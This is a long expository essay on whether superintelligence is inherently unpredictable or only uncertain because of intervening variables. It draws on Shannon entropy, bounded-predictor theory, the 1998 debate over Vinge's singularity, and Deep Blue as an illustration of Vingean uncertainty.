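# Is superintelligence inherently unpredictable, or is the road to it merely uncertain?

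## Two different reasons why the future may be hard to predict

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. The statistician I. J. Good described such an agent in 1965 under the name "ultraintelligent machine". *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) defines it as far more effective than a human brain at practically all intellectual work, including strategy, science and invention. Such an agent could change the world a great deal, so people who study the long-term future have asked whether anyone could predict what it would do. Those who answer no can do so for two quite different reasons, which they often conflate.

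One reason is the agent's intelligence. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) holds that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals (what it wants for its own sake). A broader version of this claim, close to Vernor Vinge's picture of an opaque wall across the future, covers results as well as actions. If superintelligence is inherently unpredictable in this way, we would still be uncertain about what it will do even if we knew every circumstance of its creation.

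The other reason is that intervening variables could change any distant event. For superintelligence, these include who builds the system, when, with what goals, and under what laws. Bostrom lists the order in which technologies arrive, the social and legal frameworks around them, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance. The blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016) describes a forecaster's version of the problem. Forecasters rely on simplified models, the real world departs from those models in unknown ways, and uncertainty grows quickly as they look further ahead. In its strongest form, the claim is that forecasts made today would fail even if the superintelligence itself were easy to predict, because nobody can foresee which superintelligence will exist or in what sort of world.

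Uncertainty about the road to superintelligence shrinks as events unfold. For example, once a builder has chosen the system's goals, forecasters no longer have to guess what they will be. Inherent uncertainty would be as large on the day the system starts running as it was thirty years earlier.

### A test that separates the claims

Suppose a forecaster has a complete and accurate account of everything that led to a superintelligence, including the builders, the date, the goals, the laws in force and the rival projects. If the forecaster can now predict what the superintelligence will do, the earlier difficulty came entirely from intervening variables. If the account makes no difference at all, the difficulty was inherent.

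The file has to stop when the agent starts acting on its own. If it also included the agent's later decisions, anything would be predictable, and the test could not distinguish between the two reasons for unpredictability.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an article from a research group that studies the future of AI, explains that thermal noise and quantum effects can grow until they disturb large-scale motion, and that no level of intelligence removes all of this uncertainty. Some uncertainty would therefore remain even if the agent were as simple as a thermostat. To attribute the remaining uncertainty to superior intelligence, one would have to show that it is larger than the uncertainty a much simpler agent would leave in the same surroundings.

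### The split in bits

The test has a mathematical form. It is an illustration only, since nobody has the probabilities that a real calculation would need.

The form relies on entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Krippendorff (2009), in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, explains it as the average number of yes-or-no choices needed to single out one possibility from a set. Two equally likely possibilities need one choice, or 1 bit. Four need 2 bits and eight need 3. When the outcome is certain, the entropy is 0 bits. When the possibilities are not equally likely, each one carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is its probability, and the entropy is the average surprise.

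Write O for the outcome and V for the intervening variables. Then:

H(O) = I(O;V) + H(O|V)

H(O) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. On average, reading the file would remove I(O;V) of that uncertainty and leave H(O|V).

Suppose there are four possible goals, each equally likely to end up in charge, and four possible outcomes, one matching each goal. The outcome matches the goal in charge with probability 0.9, and each of the other three outcomes has a probability of 1/30. Before the forecaster learns the goal, all four outcomes are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Afterward, the matching outcome carries a surprise of 0.15 bits and each of the others carries 4.9 bits, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 4.9, or about 0.63 bits. Learning the goal therefore removes about 1.37 bits of uncertainty and raises the chance that the forecaster's best guess is right from one in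 four to nine in ten.

| How the goal bears on the outcome | Total | Removed by the file | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal always decides the outcome | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The outcome matches the goal with probability 0.9 | 2 bits | 1.37 bits | 0.63 bits |
| The outcome matches the goal with probability 0.5 | 2 bits | 0.21 bits | 1.79 bits |
| The goal has no bearing (complete inherent unpredictability) | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

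A forecaster who has not seen the file cannot tell these rows apart, and in each row should give every outcome a credence, or degree of belief, of 25%. Nobody can now say what a superintelligence would do, but we would expect that in any row of the table, so it is no evidence that a superintelligence's behaviour is inherently unpredictable.

### Predictors with limited time and memory

Shannon's formula assumes that the forecaster sees every consequence of what is in the file. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) shows why this matters with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages reveal a lot about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a real eavesdropper can't read them.

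If a superintelligence runs on a computer, an ideal reasoner with its code and a full description of its surroundings could work out everything it will do, apart from whatever depends on chance. The claim that superintelligence is inherently unpredictable therefore has little force except for a bounded predictor, meaning a forecaster with limited time, memory and reasoning power.

Xu and colleagues adapt the formula to this case. They fix a family F of prediction methods the forecaster can use, and define the uncertainty H_F(O|V) as the lowest average surprise that any method in F can achieve. If F contains every possible method, this uncertainty equals Shannon's entropy. Removing methods from F can raise the uncertainty or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Computation can reduce uncertainty without any new facts, as when the eavesdropper breaks the code. In the example of the four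 goals, the file might give the system's goal only as millions of lines of code. A forecaster who cannot work out the goal from the code would still face 2 bits of uncertainty, while a colleague with the same file and better tools would face 0.63.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies this idea to AI systems and measures unpredictability by the error of the best predictor within a given budget. Its main illustration has six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. System A's performance depends on how winding the road is, system B's on fog, and C's and D's on both. The last two systems show no pattern that a simple method could detect. A predictor limited to one feature does well on A and B but poorly on C and D, while one that can use both features can predict all four, so the predictability of C and D depends on the predictor as well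 as the car. Chance also sets a minimum error that no predictor can beat. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even the best possible forecaster is left with about 0.88 bits of uncertainty per toss.

### What "in principle" can mean

People who call a superintelligence unpredictable in principle may mean that no computation could predict it, that no predictor weaker than the superintelligence could, or that humans cannot today. These claims differ greatly in strength.

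*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics of unpredictability for any computation. A sequence is random in the sense of the mathematician Per Martin-Löf if no algorithm can find a pattern in it. No computer program can produce such a sequence. So a superintelligence that runs as a program, with no physical randomness in its workings or its inputs, is not unpredictable in this sense, because running a copy of it would predict it. However, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that although each sequence a computer can generate has at least one predictor that succeeds on it, no computable predictor succeeds on all of them. Given any such predictor, a programmer can write a program that works out the predictor's forecast and does the opposite. It is therefore consistent to believe that some computation would predict a particular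 agent and that no single method would predict every agent.

Most discussions of superintelligence concern a predictor less intelligent than the system it is trying to predict. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The entry is about prediction without the aid of a machine. A reader objects in a comment that a person could work through a program's computations with pen and paper, but far too slowly to be useful. The objection seems right, and it means that this kind of impossibility comes from limits of time and effort.

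Cryptography offers a parallel in the strong pseudorandom generator. As Finzi and colleagues explain, this is a program whose output no reasonably fast algorithm can tell from real randomness without the secret starting number, called the seed. (Cryptographers conjecture, but have not proved, that such programs exist.) The generator is not intelligent, so failing to predict something does not show that it is cleverer than the predictor. The seed is also a fact about how the output came to be. Adding it to the file removes the uncertainty, so this case belongs with the intervening variables. A defender of inherent unpredictability needs to identify a difficulty that would remain even if the seed were known.

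In the weakest sense, something is unpredictable if people cannot predict it at present. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, describes AI systems as currently made as unpredictable "in practice and even in principle". The same passage says that engineers could, in principle, build systems with guaranteed limits on their behaviour. Its claim that AI is unpredictable "in principle" therefore applies to one way of building AI, and could become false if AI were built differently or forecasting improved. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that some phenomena look unpredictable only until a new method, or more thought, reveals the pattern.

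### Actions, outcomes and understanding

Whether an agent is predictable also depends on what one wants to know about it. In Bostrom's example, it may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be after one hour, but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five. Similarly, if an agent has 1,024 equally likely plans that all lead to the same result, a forecaster has 10 bits of uncertainty about its actions and none about the outcome. A coarse-grained prediction gives the broad result without the individual steps, which is enough for many purposes. For example, few passengers in a self-driving car need to know its route in detail if they know they will arrive safely.

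When an agent is smarter than the forecaster, the forecaster can be less sure of the agent's exact actions but more sure of their final result. Arbital calls this state *Vingean uncertainty*, and its entry on the term explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds greater than our own. A bounded predictor can predict the result from what the agent is trying to do and how good it is at doing it, without adding up guesses about each step. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes the limiting case, in which a system always achieves the best possible result. A predictor that forecasts success every time is then never wrong, however little it can tell us about the system's methods.

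All of this requires some knowledge of what the agent wants, which is part of the question of predicting a superintelligence from its goals. Many paths also lead to any desirable state of the world, and Yampolskiy thinks most of them are unsafe, so we could correctly forecast the final state and still know little about the damage done in reaching it. That is a good reason to care about actions, but it does not make outcomes unpredictable. One could reply that serious damage is itself an outcome and should be part of O.

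Prediction is also different from understanding. In an Arbital thought experiment, people find an alien machine with superconducting cables inside. They could infer that the cables carry electricity efficiently from one place to another, and predict that they will keep doing so, without knowing what the electricity is for. Someone can also understand a system without being able to predict its output, as when a student knows why each step of a pseudorandom generator is there but has no idea what number comes next.

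### Predictability by degrees

Bostrom describes "a vast gulf" between knowing exactly what will happen and having no clue, and places us somewhere in it. He counts it as a degree of predictability if we can rule out even one scenario, or have some basis for giving different probabilities to different scenarios. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a formal version of this for AI systems. An AI is weakly predictable in a new situation if observers can prove that at least one of its possible decisions would be worse than another by the AI's own standards, and strongly predictable if they can identify the single best decision.

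In the example of the four goals, a file that ruled out one outcome and left the other three equally likely would cut the uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1.58. A file that raised one outcome's probability from 25% to 40% and left the others at 20% each would cut it to about 1.92. Even these small gains are incompatible with complete inherent unpredictability, which requires that nothing in the file, including the agent's goals, should change any credence about the outcome. A single justified exclusion would therefore refute it. Yampolskiy makes the weaker claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's specific actions, though better-than-random forecasts remain possible.

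## Vernor Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable, and the replies of 1998

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, did more than anyone else to spread the idea that superintelligence makes the future unknowable. He came to the idea through a problem in writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966. Vinge later recalled that he tried a similar story about a human being, and that *Analog*'s editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can describe a chimpanzee as clever as a person, but has no model for the thoughts of a character far cleverer than any person.

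Campbell's objection was about depicting a character, which requires a novelist to supply what the character thinks and says from moment to moment. A forecaster can leave that out and still be right about how things end. Vinge nevertheless came to think that forecasting the future posed the same difficulty. In a 1983 essay for the magazine *Omni*, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes at length, he described a stone wall blocking any clear view of our future. Once technology had created intelligences greater than our own, he wrote, the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". He called this transition a singularity, after the centre of a black hole.

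Ten years later he set out the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He reported that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place godlike civilisations millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. He put it more strongly in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), explaining that he had chosen the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Two of his critics quoted that remark against him in 1998.

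### Speed and strangeness

Vinge gave two reasons for the wall, and did not separate them.

Vinge expected intelligent machines to speed up progress. Natural selection tests a change in an animal by letting the animal live or die. Humans can simulate the outcome in their heads instead, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations faster still, and to build even more intelligent machines on an even shorter time scale. He thought developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century.

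This reason concerns intervening variables. Anyone forecasting a century ahead would have to allow for as many inventions, institutions and decisions as would normally fill a million years. But a million years of ordinary human history would also be extremely hard to forecast, even if nobody in it were smarter than we are.

Vinge's other reason was the strangeness of superhuman minds. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. In his view, strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. Even good and evil might not apply to them in their usual sense, because people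 developed those ideas for separate minds that communicate slowly.

The strangeness of a superintelligence, unlike speed, is a reason to think it is inherently unpredictable. Even a complete history of how it came to exist would hardly help a reader who lacked the concepts to describe it.

Vinge argued that people could eventually understand the earlier inventions that had surprised them, but that this would not be true of minds smarter than ours. His favourite illustration was a goldfish. In a 2008 conversation that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what two people were doing when they recorded an interview. On another occasion he contrasted the goldfish with Mark Twain. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, he would understand it after a day or two of explanation, but no explanation would help the goldfish.

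The argument can be set out in four steps:

- A goldfish cannot understand human affairs, however much anyone explains.
- A strongly superhuman mind would be as far above humans as humans are above goldfish.
- Humans could therefore not understand what such a mind was doing.
- Humans cannot predict what they cannot understand.

Vinge had little evidence for the comparison behind his claim that the future is unknowable. He wrote in 1993 that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen soon after the singularity. He was also inconsistent, since he expected superhuman minds to merge and to communicate at great speed, which describes part of the future he called unknowable. In the same essay he held that humans are free to set the initial conditions, as a small push can set off an avalanche, though he added that the right push might not be obvious.

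### Bostrom's objection about planning

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed in September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later presented the comments of eight participants in book form. Vinge remarked that people in earlier conversations had usually objected that nobody could build a machine with human-level intelligence. This group most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

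Bostrom began by separating three ideas that people had combined under the word "singularity": that progress will become so fast that its curve looks almost vertical (verticality), that minds far better than ours will arrive (superintelligence), and that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom thought the first two could be true and the third false.

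He called Unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that we cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity, not just that we know little about it now. He also argued that if nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect that world, nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well.

The consequence follows. Suppose we can choose between several actions, and each possible outcome o has a value v(o). The expected value of an action is the sum of P(o) × v(o) over all outcomes, where P(o) is the probability we assign to o given that action. If we assign the same probabilities whatever we do, every action has the same expected value, and careful preparation is worth no more than carelessness.

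However, an unwelcome consequence does not make a claim false, and perhaps we really are helpless. The objection works best against someone who believes in total unpredictability but also wants to guide events, because these positions are incompatible. Vinge held both, since he asked in his 1993 essay how events might be guided so that humans survive.

It also does not count against weaker versions of the claim, because planning needs very little predictability. Suppose there are only two outcomes, good and bad, and careful work would raise the probability of the good one from 50% to 55%. Uncertainty about the outcome would fall only from 1 bit, that of a coin toss, to about 0.993 bits. Yet if the good outcome is humanity's survival, those five percentage points are worth a great deal of work. A person can therefore think a superintelligence very hard to predict and still have good reason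 to prepare for it.

Bostrom also thought that treating Unpredictability as part of the definition of the singularity created a mental block. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, compared it to the way religious believers end a discussion by invoking the will of God. The worry was reasonable. Education Futures' *The singularity and schools*, a later interview with Vinge, reports his view that discussing education after the singularity was impractical because nobody could predict or comprehend what would happen. People who wanted to know what children should learn got no answer, although a rough one might have been possible.

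### What physics and computing rule out

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and, like Bostrom, treated predictability as a matter of degree. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain who would win, but the available information justified giving Bill Clinton a very high probability of beating Bob Dole. By this standard, the future after superintelligence is completely unpredictable only if we must give every possibility the same probability.

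That standard may be too easy for a critic to meet. It is also unclear which outcomes should get equal probabilities. Extinction gets a probability of one half if the outcomes are "humans survive" and "humans die out", but one third if survival is split into "humans keep power" and "humans lose power". This is a problem for Vinge as well as for Nielsen, because a person who claims to know nothing about the future cannot express that ignorance in a single set of probabilities.

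Nielsen thought Vinge's view required three hypotheses. The Dominant AI Hypothesis is that AI systems will come to dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered. The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis is that we can make no predictions beyond that point. The Defeatist Hypothesis is that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict is useless.

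Nielsen found the first hypothesis highly questionable, for reasons to do with which kind of AI will be built. He argued that very intelligent beings may have no wish to rule, and that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth. Those doubts are about the road to superintelligence, whereas the Incomprehensibility Hypothesis assumes that a dominant AI has arrived and is about what we could predict then.

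His main reply to the other two hypotheses was that we can exclude some futures. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past. Physicists therefore have good reason to think such signals are impossible, even for a superintelligence. In 1982 two groups used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can perfectly copy unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have also proved that no conventional computer can efficiently solve the general case of Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out an enormous circuit's output from a short description of the circuit. The time and memory required are out of reach even for quite modest cases.

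Our physics could be wrong, which is a reason to be less confident in an exclusion but not to treat it as a guess. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom (2003) wrote for the World Transhumanist Association, mentions the suggestion that a superintelligence might exploit undiscovered laws, or poorly understood consequences of known ones. Nielsen's example from 1982 shows that such consequences can go unnoticed for half a century. The exclusions still refute the claim that nothing can be known, unless the evidence for physics has no weight when the subject is superintelligence.

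The limits refute little more than that, because they apply to every agent, stupid or clever, and so we can't use them to predict which of the possible things a superintelligence would do. If there were a million equally likely futures and physics ruled out half of them, the forecaster's uncertainty would fall from about 20 bits to about 19. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were arguably not so interesting. He was unsure whether we could say much about social, political and economic institutions, because forecasting them is difficult enough in our existing society. That reason is about the ordinary difficulty of forecasting rather than the difficulty of understanding a smarter mind.

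Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He agreed that Nielsen's examples were clear goals that cannot be attained.

### Whether humans are like goldfish

Hanson criticized the comparison between humans and goldfish because it assumes that minds stand on a ladder and that none can understand another much higher up. He thought the sciences of mind suggest a threshold instead. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have already crossed that threshold. Even if the best account of a new mind required concepts we lack, Hanson saw little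 reason to think nobody could explain them to us. He added that groups of people already understand things that no single member does.

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared the gap between humans and superhuman minds to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. The larger machine is faster and can hold more at once, but both are computers, whereas a wristwatch is a different kind of device.

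These arguments are good against the idea that no human could ever make sense of a superintelligence, but weaker as arguments about prediction. Hanson relied on our having "enough of us and enough time", and a bounded predictor may have neither. A problem that fits easily into 16 megabytes may be unmanageable in 4 kilobytes, even though the machines work the same way. Following an explanation of a plan also differs from foreseeing the plan. Mark Twain could have understood the internet within a day or two, but that does not mean he could have predicted it in 1890.

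In July, before the open discussion, Hanson's *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998) had come close to stating the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. With our present concepts, he wrote, we can imagine a zoo of possible minds and ask when people would want to build each kind. Nobody can work out all the ways in which those minds might interact, so our ability to predict fades into "a fog of possibilities", as it usually does. He contrasted this with the idea of an incomprehensible god, on which the world will start to produce creatures we cannot now imagine long before it has built all the minds in the zoo, and those creatures will be the ones that matter. The first kind of uncertainty comes largely from intervening variables and grows the further ahead we look, whereas an incomprehensible god would be an obstacle to prediction even in the short term.

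In the same month, Dan Clemmensen defended unknowability on the mailing list. Hanson had offered an economic paper as an example of a prediction about life after the singularity. In *Re: The Singularity*, Clemmensen (1998) objected that the paper assumed several superintelligences would exist and would want to expand. He suggested that a superintelligence that read the paper and accepted its reasoning might conclude by introspection that all such minds would prefer to merge. He also saw no reason to think that humans would understand a superintelligence's art.

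The objection about merging is strong against that forecast, but much of it depends on how many superintelligences there are at first and what they want. If we knew their number and goals, we could check Hanson's assumptions. A superintelligence might still reason its way to a conclusion that Hanson had not considered, and only this part of the objection supports the claim that superintelligence is inherently unpredictable.

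The computer scientist Hal Finney, writing on the same list, accepted the goldfish analogy, or at least a version with insects, but denied that it supported Vinge's conclusion. He argued that insects probably do not understand anything, so we should ask what they do instead. A butterfly's instincts contain a rough model of the world in which large moving animals, including humans, are threats. Some people who come near a butterfly do want to catch it, and when it flies away from them, it acts on a correct prediction. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches manage well around humans without any idea of what a human is. By analogy, we might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds and miss nearly everything else.

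Finney's example shows that a very simple creature can make useful coarse-grained predictions about a vastly more intelligent one without understanding it. This undermines the goldfish argument, which assumes that prediction requires understanding. But Finney claimed too much when he suggested that insects predict the aspects of human behaviour that they care about. A cockroach that flees from footsteps has no defence against a poison it has never encountered, or against the demolition of the building. Natural selection also fitted insects' responses to large animals over millions of years, through countless deaths. Humans meeting a superintelligence for the first time would have no such preparation, and an act they failed to foresee might kill them.

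Bostrom also argued that we can predict something without fully understanding it. Suppose we knew that a superintelligence would fill the universe with pleasure. We would be like goldfish in being unable to imagine how the most intense of those experiences felt, but we would still have predicted an important fact about the universe. In the same commentary, he argued that some of a superintelligence's behaviour would be predictable from economic rationality, and that knowing its values could let us predict much of the rest.

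### Vinge's replies

Vinge replied generously to the commentators and conceded a good deal. He restated his position as the claim that technology could plausibly create superhuman intelligence within a fairly short time, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. He also explained that he had taken the word "singularity" from general relativity and mathematics, where it marks a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. That usage does not support "completely unknowable", because it may be possible to find a better model when one fails.

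Vinge replied to Hanson's argument about general minds that he had no "killer argument", but that his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He acknowledged that his reasons depended partly on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, especially on an analogy with networks of computers. This is awkward, because arguing in this way that superhuman minds are unknowable requires knowing something about them.

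Over the previous five or ten years, however, he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He described a creature whose conscious self was not much deeper than a human's but whose intuition was extraordinarily good, because it drew on vast amounts of unconscious processing. He pointed out that human minds already work somewhat like this. Such a creature would be easier to imagine than a god, though a forecaster might still not be able to predict what its intuition would produce.

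Vinge also continued to enjoy speculating about superhuman minds. He wrote that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be a matter of life and death. This answers Bostrom's complaint about planning, but only by abandoning the claim Bostrom was criticizing.

In *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He regarded timing as the central issue. Most thoughtful people would agree, he wrote, that our descendants' world might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of progress. Vinge expected comparable changes within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson asked for an analysis to support this. The request was fair, but it shifted the question from whether the future can be known to how soon it will change. Faster change could make the near future as hard to predict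 as the distant future ordinarily is, even if no mind were beyond our understanding.

Ten years after the concessions of 1998, Vinge told Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of the "event horizon" than most people. He recalled a 1982 conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with him about everything except the word "singularity". Moravec intended to "ride that curve" and expected events to be quite clear to him as they happened. Vinge accepted that if humans became smarter along the way, the unintelligibility he had described might be moot.

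Moravec's reply makes unknowability relative to the observer. A person with an enhanced mind might understand in 2060 what nobody can understand today. That possibility does not help a forecaster who has to decide something now, and it offers little comfort to anyone who is not enhanced.

### Abrupt change and urgency

In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom returned to the distinction he had drawn at the symposium. He noted that unpredictability is logically distinct from abruptness, so anyone who believes in unpredictability has to argue for it separately. Each can occur without the other. Demolishing a tower takes seconds, but engineers can predict where the rubble will fall. A language changes over centuries, yet nobody can say how its speakers will pronounce it in a thousand years.

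Later writers on the singularity have often followed this advice. *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines a singularity hypothesis by a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. Unpredictability is not part of the definition. Sandberg surveyed mathematical models of the singularity and found many models of growth but few of how predictability itself might change. This did not surprise him, since experts are usually bad at long-term forecasting "even without singularities". That is true, but it applies to forecasts in general and is no evidence that smarter minds are harder to predict.

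The futurist David Wood put unpredictability back into the definition of the singularity. In his chapter for Transpolitica, he defines it as an unprecedented break in human history that begins with AI systems comprehensively more intelligent than humans, takes at most perhaps a decade, and has outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". He calls this last element inherent unpredictability.

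Wood argued that Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable does not conflict with his own view that we have no time to lose. He reasoned that we can expect profound changes because superintelligent beings will probably have ideas and intentions that we cannot conceive. He compared this to a nuclear bomb triggered by the decay of a radioactive atom. We cannot predict when the bomb will explode, but we know the explosion will be devastating.

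The comparison does show that uncertainty and urgency are compatible, because the most important fact about the bomb is predictable. If we had no idea whether the device would destroy a city or do no harm, we would have much less reason to evacuate. Wood's urgency likewise depends on broad predictions, including that the changes will be very large and that humans will probably lose control of them. It also requires that acting beforehand would make some outcomes more likely. His position is therefore consistent only if his "practically impossible to foresee" falls well short of Vinge's "completely unknowable".

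His illustrations also have little to do with intelligence. The bomb's timing depends on physical chance. He adds that nobody could predict how legislators would respond to the explosion, but legislators are ordinary people. He then quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who observed in 1873 that influences too small for a finite being to notice can have enormous results, as when a spark starts a forest fire. Someone who knew about the spark could predict the fire. Only Wood's remark about ideas that we cannot conceive bears on whether a smarter mind is inherently harder to predict, and he supports it with Vinge's comparison between humans and the animals that watch them.

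Wood also calls the date of the singularity "inherently unpredictable". His reasons are that transistor miniaturisation has slowed, software advances irregularly, a single breakthrough can lead to much wider progress, and research depends on a stable society. All of these are intervening variables, and none would leave the date in doubt once a superintelligence was running.

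## The chess program whose moves cannot be predicted but whose victory can

In 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Kasparov recalls in "The Chess Master and the Computer", in *The New York Review of Books*, that it evaluated 200 million possible moves a second. Its designers could not tell which move it would make without running the program. If they could, they could have played the same moves themselves, and none of them was nearly that good. But they knew that it would try to win. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue to illustrate Vingean uncertainty, in which a forecaster is surer of the result than of the moves.

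Chess is a good place to look for inherent unpredictability because it has almost no intervening variables. The rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and everyone knows that each player wants to win. A forecaster looking at the position already has most of the relevant information. If the next move is still hard to guess, the cause is the forecaster's limited skill and time.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays chess badly, so in any position he would guess the same move for both men. His belief that Kasparov is stronger changes his prediction of who will win, but not his prediction of any move. Similarly, he can be confident that a friend driving him through an unfamiliar city will get him to the airport, if the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well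 enough and knows the roads. He doesn't need to know the route, or even where the journey starts.

One reader of the essay saw nothing remarkable in this, since a thermostat also has predictable results and unpredictable actions. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reader is right that a system doesn't need intelligence for this. But someone who knew the weather and the number of people could predict when the heating would come on, whereas someone who knows the whole chess position still can't predict Deep Blue's move.

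### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital makes the point with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down a probability for every legal move. You can easily keep these probabilities calibrated. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each of them 5%, exactly one will be played, so moves you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time. A better player would give sensible moves higher probabilities.

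RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. If you think there is a 30% chance that Deep Blue will move its knight, RandomBlue moves its knight 30% of the time. Your predictions for both opponents are therefore the same on every turn, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

Suppose, for example, that on each turn you assign a total probability of 10% to moves that are blunders, which you failed to rule out but could punish once you saw them. The chance that RandomBlue gets through 40 turns without playing one is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Deep Blue avoids nearly all of them. The 10% reflected your uncertainty about which moves were good, but RandomBlue actually plays the blunders 10% of the time. It even plays worse than you do, because you would always choose the best move you could see and it chooses that move only some of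 the time.

Only a bounded predictor can hold these beliefs. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each one given the moves before it:

P(game) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If your move probabilities for Deep Blue and RandomBlue match in every possible position, and you would play the same way against both, then each possible game has the same probability against either opponent. Your probability that Deep Blue wins, which is the sum over all the games it wins, must then equal your probability that RandomBlue wins. An ideal reasoner who expected different results would notice the conflict and revise either the move forecasts or the forecast of the result. People cannot add up so many games, so they rely on separate evidence about the result, such as Deep Blue's record. That evidence deserves more trust than their move forecasts, which depend on their own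 weak chess.

### What a surprising move reveals

The difference between the two opponents is clearest when one of them makes a move that you thought unlikely. If RandomBlue makes it, you can expect an early win, because a randomly chosen move is probably bad. If Deep Blue makes the same move, you can expect to lose sooner. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so a move that looked poor to you probably has a merit you missed.

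Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose your opponent could sacrifice the queen, and you think there is a 5% chance that the sacrifice is sound (the figure is again invented). If your opponent plays it, how much you should change that estimate depends on how much more likely this opponent is to play a sacrifice when it is sound than when it is unsound.

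| Who sacrifices the queen | Chance of playing it if sound | Chance of playing it if unsound | Your credence that it is sound, after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomBlue | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| An average player | 50% | 10% | 21% |
| Deep Blue, with good alternatives | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| Deep Blue, in a lost position | 90% | 30% | 14% |

The last row reflects an observation by the AI researcher Richard Ngo about how bounded players should reason. A queen sacrifice that looks pointless is very suspicious when the opponent had many good moves, but much less so when the opponent was already losing and risked little by trying something strange.

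Ngo starts from minimax, which searches through possible continuations on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. With unlimited computing power, minimax would play perfectly. But a player who can search only a little way ahead needs to allow for an opponent who has seen further. Ngo concludes that such a player should suspect a hidden tactic behind an apparently bad move, complicate the game when behind, and keep it simple when ahead. He recommends playing against LeelaPieceOdds, a program designed to beat humans after giving up one or more pieces at the start. Its opponents keep feeling that they ought to be winning, but cannot find a way to use their advantage.

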